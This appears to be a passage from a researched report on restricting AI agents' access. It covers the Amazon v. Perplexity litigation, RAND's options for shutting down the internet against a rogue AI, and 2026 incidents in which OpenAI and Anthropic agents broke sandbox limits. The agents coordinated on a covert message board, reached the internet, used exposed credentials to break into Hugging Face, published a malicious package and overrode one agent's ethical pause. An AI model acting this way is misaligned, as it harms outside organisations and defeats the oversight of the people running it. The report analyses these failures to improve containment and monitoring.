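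On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's protected systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. Perplexity also had to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. Its Comet browser could still be used on the rest of the web, according to The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit*. Chesney relied on *Power Ventures*, an earlier case in which a company kept using Facebook's site with users' permission after Facebook had told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the law in a similar way.

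Perplexity had to notify its staff and affiliates of the order and certify its compliance to the court. A false certificate would be serious, but the certificate is still Perplexity's own account of its behaviour. Amazon could look for violations in its logs, but it said they didn't reliably distinguish the Assistant from a customer. Perplexity's servers would have held better evidence, because they received the screenshots and sent the instructions. A court can order a company to hand over such records if the company has kept them.

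Nobody had a chance to test these checks. Chesney suspended her order for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal, and on 16 March the Ninth Circuit suspended it again (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). The appeals court set the order aside on 4 August.

The appeals court decided that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's, because everything passed through the user's browser. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, and the judges took this to mean a person or a company. They considered the Assistant a tool, so the user was the one who accessed Amazon. They distinguished *Power Ventures* because the court in that case had assumed access without examining the question.

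Amazon had argued that the agent's actions belonged to Perplexity because Perplexity's servers directed them. This argument has some force, since the judges accepted that the Assistant can't navigate the site without instructions from those servers. But the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* notes that the judges also worried about exposing individual users to prosecution. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes them as adding that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

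The court limited its decision to the evidence before it, which concerned an agent working through the user's own browser. If a company's agent contacts Amazon directly from the company's data centre, the company will find it harder to argue that only the user accessed the site. That agent is also easier to block, because its requests come from the company's addresses. An agent in the user's browser is therefore both harder for a website to detect and harder to challenge under the hacking law.

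Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable, according to Eslinger's *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (2026). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but let claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026). At that point, thirteen months after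 Amazon sued, no court order was keeping the Assistant out of Amazon's store.

Amazon was quicker when it acted by itself. In September 2026 it blocked Muse, a Meta AI assistant that can shop for its users, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that began, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself, but it still recognised and blocked at least some of Muse's visits. It isn't known how many got through.

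### Whom an order binds

Three parties could be responsible for what an agent does: the developer who made it, the operator who runs it and the user who gives it a task. Perplexity developed the Assistant and runs the servers it depends on, so a court order telling the company to stop should work. Perplexity can program its servers to stop sending instructions for Amazon's site, which would affect every copy of Comet at once. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* takes the August ruling to mean that a developer isn't automatically responsible for its agent's activity, even if it supplies the instructions. The ruling makes an order to stop harder to obtain, but doesn't change how well it would work.

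The March injunction didn't bind Comet's users, who were not parties to the case. However, Amazon's customers must follow its Conditions of Use, and Amazon can close the account of anyone who breaks them. In principle it could also sue customers individually, but each suit would stop only one person, and Amazon would gain little from suing people who want to buy from it.

Courts address orders to people and organisations, which can read them and lose money or liberty for ignoring them. An order cannot bind an AI agent itself, so it has to go to somebody who can control the agent.

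With an open-weight model, a court may have no one within reach who can stop the system, since the developer can't recall downloaded copies. A copy's operator could stop it, but anyone can be the operator, and the model contains no record of who that is. In the United States, a plaintiff can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to make internet or cloud providers identify who used an address or account. If this leads only to a stolen account or a provider abroad that won't cooperate, there is nobody to serve. The court can still order a provider within its reach to cut off the copy's connection or rented computer, but this works only until the copy runs somewhere else.

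Governments would face the same difficulty in an emergency. In *Infinite Potential*, the US research organisation RAND describes an exercise it ran in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by AI agents. A key need was to identify who was responsible before settling on an international response.

### Shutting down the internet

If an AI system had spread around the world and nobody could identify or control its operators, a government might consider cutting off the networks it used. Vermeer (2025) examined this extreme case for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He assumed that the AI posed an imminent and catastrophic threat to humanity and to the US government, and looked for global measures that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. One was to shut down the internet,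 which the United States could attempt in three ways.

The first way to shut down the internet is to stop the routing of traffic. The internet consists of roughly 200,000 separately run networks, which announce to one another the addresses they can reach. If the largest of them, the *Tier 1* providers, all withdrew their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. To do this, the US government would need to control nearly all of these companies at the same time, and most are probably based abroad. Monitoring systems would detect the disruption and might reverse it automatically, and a capable AI might set up routes through smaller networks.

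Disabling the *domain name system*, which translates names such as example.com into numeric addresses, looks more manageable. Only 12 organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system, which have nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Other servers keep copies of the records, so lookups would not all fail immediately, but Vermeer expects most to fail after about a day. However, names exist for people's convenience and software can use numeric addresses directly, so the shutdown might hamper people more than the AI.

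The remaining option is to disconnect the equipment. There are more than 1,000 operating *exchange points*, buildings where networks join, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. A few sites carry a disproportionate share of the traffic, and Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of it. Trying to cut off everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and satellites and private links would still carry some data. He considers a complete physical disconnection impossible in any useful time.

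Any of these shutdowns would do great harm, because hospitals, payment systems, industrial controls, traffic management, public safety and the armed forces all rely on the internet. A shutdown would also only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every machine it occupied, and organise this without the internet.

Vermeer's other two options are no more promising. One is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. He calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 detonations. Ordinary buildings might shield many of the computers, and other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for an attack. The other is to release specialised AI programs that would delete the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. He rates this as relatively more likely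 to work, but such programs are speculative and might also escape control.

He concluded that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, so preventing such a crisis is even more important. He was judging a hard case, because he considered only global measures that one country could take without preparation. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he expects to do less damage where the targets are known. If governments and companies agreed on plans in advance, they could also act together on networks and machines that the United States can't control alone.

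## How network and tool limits held in 2026

If nobody can reliably recall an AI system once it has spread, the limits its developer sets beforehand matter a lot. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and others disclosed that agents had got past such limits, mostly during training or tests of how well the agents could attack computers.

The failures were of four kinds, and each needs a different repair. Sometimes a misconfiguration left no working limit. Sometimes the agent misused a service it was allowed to use. Sometimes the limit was only an instruction. In the most serious case, agents broke limits that software was enforcing.

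| Case | Intended limit | Kind of failure | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, May and June | No internet for many tasks; no contact between separate agents | Permitted service misused, then an enforced limit broken | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July | The same, after repairs | Enforced limits broken | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic's cyber tests, from April | No contact with real organisations | Misconfiguration | Anthropic |
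| UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests | Only actions that the testers had sanctioned | Probably an instruction only | The Institute |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | No live internet | Misconfiguration | OpenAI |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

An August 2026 technical report from OpenAI describes the sandboxes in which it trains and tests its models, many of which have a shell, a browser and a package installer. Some tasks were supposed to run without an internet connection, and others had limited browsing. The sandboxes got their software from a package server inside OpenAI's research network, not from public registries. That server could reach the internet to fetch packages, which made it the kind of permitted intermediary that weakens any allowlist.

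The trouble began when the limits made some tasks impossible. On 8 May an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to online files it couldn't open. It tried to get a connection by breaking into the package server, but failed. On 12 May another agent needed a different missing file and left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the server as a message board. They could write there without breaking in because OpenAI had given them a shared credential. By misusing a service they were permitted to use, they undid the separation OpenAI had intended between agents.

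On 26 May, agents broke an enforced limit by reaching the internet through a flaw in the package server. The same day, in unrelated work, other agents reached it through a web cache that OpenAI provided for browsing. They used credentials that people had left publicly exposed to write to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July intrusion.

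That intrusion grew out of ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran it without its usual safety filters to measure the most its models could do. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI let them reason for longer. How hard an agent tries to get around a limit therefore depends partly on its task. An operator can reduce such attempts by checking that the task is possible within the limit, and by training the agent to stop when it isn't.

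On 9 July an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out through the package server. Over the next four days, agents used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials and flaws in the company's own systems to run code on 41 of its server processes. They also copied four private code repositories.

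OpenAI says the agents were cheating by looking for solutions to the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated separately and thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). In both accounts, nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

The refusal on 9 July shows that one layer worked, but a second layer helps only if it fails independently of the first. If two independent limits each fail once in a hundred attempts, both will fail on the same attempt once in ten thousand. OpenAI's outbound controls allowed traffic through the package server, so a flaw in the server was also a way around the controls.

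### Fifty-four days to discovery

OpenAI's own timeline gives the detection delay.

| Date in 2026 | Days since 26 May | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | 0 | Agents gain unintended internet access |
| 27 June | 32 | A security alert leads staff to the message board; the test continues |
| 5 July | 40 | Staff find that agents control the package server, and begin repairs |
| 8 July | 43 | Agents regain internet access |
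| 11 July | 46 | Agents obtain secrets from Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | 51 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | 54 | An alert starts the investigation that uncovers the agents' role |
| 20 July | 55 | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |

Signs of trouble appeared during the 54 days between the first internet access and the decisive alert. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw message-board activity and disallowed internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected an agent scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and the package server, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Detection had worked by then, but OpenAI made the wrong decision about how to respond.

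On 5 July, staff responded more forcefully but still treated the problem as a faulty server. Agents' activity had knocked the server out, and when staff went to restore it, they found that agents had gained administrator control. Staff rebuilt the server, blocked the flaw they had found and withdrew the shared credential from new work. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the incident didn't understand that agents were communicating, or why it mattered. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Agents found another flaw and were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July (all times here are UTC), less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

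The delay also affected training. The model behind most of the July activity was in training while the message board and the unintended connection existed, and the training rewarded some agents for probing their surroundings. OpenAI thinks this probably made agents more likely to use the package server as a message board in July. An undetected breach can therefore do more damage during training than in a finished product, because the model may learn from it.

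Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It disclosed the incident three days after the intrusion ended and four days before OpenAI traced the activity to its own agents. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's package server. The agents had used other people's credentials, which probably made the intrusion harder to attribute.

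The alert that worked came at 12:03 on 19 July, but staff didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its monitoring tool, and took control of a machine outside their container. As in the ROME case, a general security tool raised the alert. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before acting, but they weren't running on these tests.

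### Missing limits

Anthropic's case is simpler because the models didn't need to break out of anything. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the company disclosed on 30 July that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cyber tests. The tests dated back to April, so the public didn't hear of the earliest ones for three to four months. Anthropic may have known for some of that time.

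In one of the tests, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI that ran on 15 systems. If the test's traffic had gone through a gateway, a rule like the one in NVIDIA's sample policy, which lets agents download from PyPI but not publish there, would have stopped the upload. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

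A missing limit is much easier to find than an unknown software flaw. Before each run, the operator can try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox and cancel the run if the attempt succeeds. The test needs repeating because, as OpenAI warns, gaps often appear later, through human error or through several unrelated changes that only matter together.

OpenAI's 20 September incident shows that a simple connection test can also miss a way out. A model in training exploited a misconfigured name-lookup service to get out of an environment that was supposed to be offline. It reached an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Most routes were closed, so a test that tried only ordinary web connections would probably have found no way out.

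OpenAI caught this breach the same day, far sooner than the 54 days it took before. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives 1 October as the end of the pause that followed, so the pause began on 20 September, the day of the breach. After July, though, OpenAI had good reason to be looking for this kind of breach.

### When the limit is only an instruction

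Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its cyber tests. They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Trying to create an online identity requires some kind of connection, so the Institute apparently gave the models internet access and relied on them to stay within the permitted work. If so, the models ignored an instruction but didn't break through a technical barrier.

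The July messages show how weak that kind of limit can be. One agent rejected "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" in its written reasoning and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on as though somebody had authorised the attack. Pirch and colleagues identified this weakness in written instructions, which later text can override. Other agents read the same message board, described the activity as unethical and left.

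Instructions still make a large difference to how often things go wrong. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's production harness and standing instructions. These were OpenAI's own early experiments, and they changed the harness and instructions together, so they don't show how much the wording contributed. If one run in ten had gone wrong before, a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten failures in every 10,000 runs. A company that runs agents at that scale needs an enforced limit as well as instructions.

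OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another case, this one from ordinary work rather than a cyber test. OpenAI paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after employees using it saw failures that tests before deployment had missed. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the model once tried to log in to its user's other machines while looking for a missing resource. It also probed other employees' machines, without success. On another occasion it issued a command that would have ended every program it had permission to end, but by luck the command timed out. OpenAI added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after that, and loosened the controls somewhat because the first version had been deliberately cautious.

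Less is known about agents' use of public websites. Lowyat.NET mentions reports that OpenAI agents broke into an Australian government website, hijacked a German-language site and used obscure websites to communicate with one another (*OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*). The Associated Press linked OpenAI's September pause in training to agents that had probed US government sites over the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, 2026). Using a public site as a message board resembles what agents did with the package server. But an open website is a permitted service only if the agent was allowed on the internet, so these cases could belong to more than one kind.

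### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

A run of reported failures doesn't show that limits usually fail. Cases become public when an outsider is harmed, or when a company looks for problems and chooses to publish what it finds. Agents that are blocked and give up rarely get reported, and escapes that nobody notices can't be, so the public record leaves out both successes and failures.

The published cases are also only a small part of what companies know about. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It has publicly named only a few. Some of the incidents may be trivial, such as an agent trying an exposed password that no longer worked.

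Most of the detail comes from the companies themselves, which have reasons to appear candid and to stress how different their tests are from their products. The Hugging Face case is better supported than the rest because Hugging Face saw the intrusion independently, the security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's key findings, and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the models' behaviour. The AI Security Institute's count is even more independent, since the Institute was testing models made by others.

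Many of the failures occurred with safeguards reduced. The model that drove the Hugging Face intrusion was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and it ran without the filters and instructions that customers' agents have. A customer's coding agent is probably much less likely to behave this way. But the results do apply to training and testing, where developers first run their newest models and turn safeguards off on purpose.

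The main gap in the evidence is a count of the runs in which a limit held. OpenAI says it reviewed millions of runs after the incident, but it didn't publish that count. METR reported that about 1,200 agents used the July message board and about 700 joined the attack. Those figures give the share of agents that joined the attack after getting past the limit on communication, but not the share of all agents that got past it. The AI Security Institute's 19 actions could have come from 19 runs or from far fewer.

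There are scattered examples of limits holding. The package server withstood the attempt on 8 May, and the rebuilt one blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July. Gateways commonly log the requests they block, so developers could publish the number of blocked requests alongside the number of escapes with little extra work. Without both, nobody can tell whether ten known escapes came from a thousand attempts or a million.

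### Taking access away and returning it

OpenAI first responded to the July discovery by cutting access broadly. On 20 July it blocked outbound traffic from its research sandboxes and required them to run inside small virtual machines. It later removed the package server from that environment. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI had also paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI restored a more limited form of code execution fairly quickly. Staff then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one, and many were still waiting in mid-August.

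OpenAI had trouble shutting down all work involving the internal model's family, even though it owned the machines. Its staff reported that they had shut it all down by 23 July, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version.

In August OpenAI announced that it had also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety. The reasons were the Hugging Face incident and evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be exceptionally good at attacking computers. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

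The biggest lasting change was to monitoring. OpenAI now requires it for all training and evaluation in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Automated detectors pass suspicious activity to slower, more thorough ones, which can page staff. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. If staff had followed that rule on 19 July, the tests would have stopped by about 12:33, roughly two hours before agents read the 956 secrets.

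OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it watches, a substantial burden that the company has so far accepted. It believes the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident and improving its detection of the behaviour involved. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but as of 22 October they hadn't verified the fixes.

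The September pause was stricter because it covered tool use. OpenAI said it would stop other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This is about as far as an access restriction can go without switching the model off. It also prevents nearly everything that makes an agent useful, so a company is unlikely to keep it up for long.

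During the pause, OpenAI assigned teams of agents to attack its own research environments. It had kept a few connections for measurements, logs and authentication. Business Standard quotes OpenAI as saying the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services". The agents escaped from virtual machines, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found a covert channel in shared processor hardware, the type of leak that Lipner thought too expensive to close. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI fixed flaws in several virtual machine products and expanded its monitoring to check for agents that try to collaborate.

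OpenAI drew some reassurance from the exercise because it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That finding doesn't rule out difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would catch. As Anderson warned in 1972, a failed attack doesn't prove that a system is secure. Still, attacks by the developer's strongest agents are a much harder test than the handful of checks that most sandboxes get.

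OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. It restored tool use but not live internet access during training. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI described an "offline world" of stored web pages in which models can practise browsing and using applications. This works for training because models can learn to search as well from stored pages as from live ones, but it wouldn't suit an agent that has to book a flight.

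The offline world still isn't physically disconnected. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting data centres off completely would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world, according to Lowyat.NET. He questioned whether the extra security would be worth the cost.

OpenAI has also changed what it requires before a training run begins. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argued that developers should have to document the risks and safeguards before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI now uses its later containment tests in decisions about whether to continue a run. For access restrictions, this shifts some of the work from catching escapes to showing beforehand that the limits are likely to hold.

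On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company was still training frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI concluded there that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models, and it now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. It plans to keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but when it announced the policy it didn't say what improvements would be enough.

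## The argument that bans weaken as access spreads

In November 1998 Maxine Chesney, the judge who later granted Amazon's injunction against Perplexity, sentenced two California boys, aged 16 and 17, for attacks on a US military computer network. She barred them for three years from possessing a modem, working as computer consultants, or using a computer out of sight of a teacher, librarian, employer or other approved person. A few days later Duncan Frissell posted the Reuters report of the sentence to Cypherpunks, a mailing list about cryptography and privacy, under the title *Usual Computer Ban* (1998). He thought the ban could work only if the court imprisoned the boys, because "computers and connections are a bit too ubiquitous."

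The technology blog Techdirt made a fuller version of this argument seven years later, in *Is Banning The Internet From Computer Criminals A Viable Punishment?* (2005). It discussed a man who had broken into his school's computers and taken thousands of people's personal details. He could go online only for work and school, with approval and supervision. Techdirt asked whether he could still buy a phone with a data connection, make calls over the internet, or own the televisions and appliances that would soon come with internet access. Judges reviewing such bans have since made similar points.

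### Four claims in one

The argument combines four claims, and each of them could be true without the others:

- **There are more routes to guard.** This was Frissell's point. Every new computer or connection is one more thing for a probation officer to watch.
- **Legitimate need forces exceptions.** The man in Techdirt's example still had to work and study, so the court could not bar him completely.
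- **Access hides inside ordinary objects.** A reader commenting as "zcat" asked whether an internet-connected Coke machine would count.
- **Other people can lend their access.** The same reader mentioned open wireless networks and internet cafés.

All four have counterparts for an AI agent. Exceptions to a ban correspond to the entries on the agent's allowlist. A shell or a browser appears as a single entry in a list of tools, which hides the access it provides. The counterpart of lending occurred at OpenAI, where agents used credentials that strangers had left exposed.

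### Counting the routes

The claim about routes is easy to state as a formula. Suppose there are *n* routes to the network, the enforcer leaves each one open with probability *p*, and these failures are independent of one another. Any given route is closed with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them are closed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one is open is therefore

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*.

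| Routes | Chance that at least one is open, if *p* is 1% | Value of *p* needed to keep that chance at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.05% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.105% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 0.035% |

An enforcer with a 99 percent chance of closing each route will usually close all of them if there are ten, but will nearly always miss at least one if there are 300. As the last column shows, with 30 times as many routes, the enforcer's failure rate on each must be about 30 times lower to keep the same overall chance of success.

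The 1 percent figure is an illustration, since nobody has measured *p* for people or agents. The formula also gives only the chance that an open route exists, and someone still has to find it. At 1 percent, that takes 100 attempts on average. A teenager on probation would have to visit many libraries and cafés to make that many attempts, but a program can try 100 addresses in seconds. In this respect, the argument applies more strongly to software than to the people it was first made about.

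Some routes are also open more often than others, and a single bad one can matter more than the number of routes. If 299 routes are each open once in 10,000 times, the chance that at least one is open is 2.9 percent. Adding one more route that is open half the time raises it to 51.5 percent. An enforcer with limited time should therefore look for the worst route before trying to improve all of them.

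### What a gateway changes

If all of an agent's traffic must pass through a gateway, it hardly matters how many other connections exist, such as one at a nearby café. The agent can reach only the destinations the operator has permitted, unless it exploits a flaw in the gateway or a permitted service lets it reach further than the operator intended.

The package-installing agent described earlier needed four destinations. If each has a 1 percent chance of being open in this sense, the chance that at least one is open is 3.9 percent, or 4.9 percent if the gateway counts as a fifth route with the same failure rate. For OpenAI's preset list of 71 domains, the chance is 51 percent before counting the gateway. Like the earlier numbers, these are not measured, but they show how much an operator can lower the risk by keeping the list short.

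The spread of access still affects a system behind a gateway. As more work moves online, an agent needs more destinations to be useful, and its operator adds them. The effect depends on how many services the job requires, and that number can grow even if the operator never makes a mistake. It doesn't have to grow much, since one internal package server was enough in OpenAI's case.

### When failures are not independent

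Routes often share software, suppliers or administrators, so they tend to fail together. Suppose all 300 routes depend on the same lock, which fails 1 percent of the time. The chance that at least one route is open is then 1 percent, compared with 95.1 percent if the routes failed independently, but when the lock fails, all 300 open. The chance is highest if no two routes ever fail at the same time. It is then *n* × *p*, which reaches 100 percent at 100 routes.

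*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all depended on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Stein (2026) warns in *How are AI agents used?* that a fault in a widely used model spreads to every agent built on it, and if those agents can act in important systems, many of them could fail together. A restriction that depends on the model's good behaviour could therefore hold almost everywhere for months and then fail in thousands of places after one bad update, and its past success would give little warning.

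Communication between agents makes their escape attempts even less independent. If each of 1,200 agents has to find its own way out, most may never manage it. But once one agent succeeds and posts its method where the others can read it, they no longer have to search. Shared software gives the enforcer a similar advantage, because one patch fixes a common flaw on every system that installs the patch.

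### Hosted systems, copied systems and people

Frissell made an exception for prison, and a hosted AI is always in a similar situation. It runs on machines a company controls and can't go to another computer. The company decides which connections exist, can record all their traffic, and can stop the system without a hearing.

The owner can also change the restrictions far more often than a court could. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for giving staff permissions by role because nobody could reissue them for every task. An agent's task arrives as text that software can read, so a system can work out the permissions as it assigns the work. If the system never issues a credential, the agent can't misuse it, however capable the agent becomes. This is an advantage over supervising people, but it covers only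 the credentials that the system controls, so it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from using the ones they found elsewhere.

A developer may also own every route without knowing about all of them, as OpenAI learned when its agents attacked the company's own research environments in September. For a large developer, some of the many routes that Frissell had in mind are inside its own network.

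Whether an AI counts as hosted depends on who is trying to restrict it. Someone running an open-weight model on a laptop has full control of that copy's connections, but the model's developer has none, and neither does a court that doesn't know the laptop exists. If a court finds the operator and bans the model, it has to enforce the ban against a person, who can buy another laptop. Frissell's original argument then applies, with the operator in place of the teenagers.

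A system that spread copies of itself without an operator's help would be even harder to restrict. *4. Environments for killing AIs* (2013), a post on the online forum LessWrong, imagined several advanced AIs that had agreed to limit how fast they improved themselves. It concluded that if one cheated, the others might be unable to cut it off in the computing environment of 2013.

All four claims appear in the post's reasoning. Millions of poorly secured machines could hold copies of the AI, so there were too many routes to block. Copies could sit unnoticed among ordinary files, and finding one wouldn't lead to the rest, which is the problem film studios face with pirated films. Even if every government agreed to switch off all computers at the same hour, hospitals would keep theirs running on their own power. People could also store a copy for the AI without knowing what it was.

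The post then offered a partial reply, that most connected devices would be little use to an AI that needed processing power, storage and fast connections together. The networking company Cisco had estimated in 2012 that there were more than 8 billion connected devices, about 1.2 per person. The post put the number of "serious" devices at about 1,000,000, counting each office or campus network as one. If defenders could watch most of those, the rogue AI might survive on the rest, but it would have too few resources to overtake the defenders. One reader doubted this and expected the AI to find its way back online.

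The 1,000,000 was a rough guess, and the reply works only if the AI needs a lot of computing power. That is a better assumption for a model with a trillion parameters than for one that fits on a laptop. The scenario also remains hypothetical, since models struggled to copy themselves in the AI Security Institute's tests.

| | Hosted AI | Copied AI | Supervised person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls its routes | The owner of the machines | Whoever controls each machine with a copy | Nobody completely |
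| How it reaches another computer | Only through a connection the owner left open | Someone moves it, or it finds a machine with enough memory | On foot |
| Who can lend it access | Permitted services, other agents, people who expose credentials | Anyone with a suitable machine | Friends, employers, cafés |
| What an enforcer can do after a breach | Stop it and rebuild its environment | Search for every copy | Take the person back to court |
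| Whom a threat of punishment can influence | The owner and staff | Operators, if anyone can identify them | The person |

### Threatening an AI with punishment

A person may obey a ban they could easily break because they could go to prison for breaking it. That threat works even where no officer is watching, so it partly makes up for the number of ways around the ban. Nothing similar is likely to work on an AI.

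Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish specific deterrence, which discourages the offender from offending again, from general deterrence, which discourages everybody else. They think AI as currently operated probably won't respond to punishment, although someone could in theory build an AI that did. A programmer could make an AI obey court orders or change its behaviour after a conviction, but it may be more effective to program it to follow the law from the start. That is easier for a simple rule, such as not driving through a red light, than for a rule with unspecified exceptions for emergencies.

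General deterrence is more promising because people can learn from what happens to an AI. If a court orders the destruction of a profitable system, its owner loses the income, and other developers and owners have a reason to be more careful. Abbott and Sarch describe Random Darknet Shopper, a program in a 2015 art project that received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend in an online marketplace. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, then later returned everything except the Ecstasy. The seizure could not deter the program, but the people behind it could see what might happen if they ran it again.

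They were writing before language-model agents became common. A current agent can at least read a threat, but the threat has no more force than any other written instruction. Developers can also make a behaviour rarer by penalising it during training. Abbott and Sarch count reprogramming as a possible form of punishment for an AI, so this training could be called punishment, but it changes the system rather than deterring it.

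They conclude that punishing AI directly isn't justified, because it would require radical legal changes and could have significant drawbacks. They prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, possibly with wider civil liability. For an access restriction, this means threatening penalties against someone who controls the AI's access. Their hardest cases are those where no identifiable person is criminally to blame. If no operator can be found either, as could happen with a copied system, an enforcer can't rely on deterrence and has to block access by technical means, which are weakest in such cases.

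### How much access agents already have

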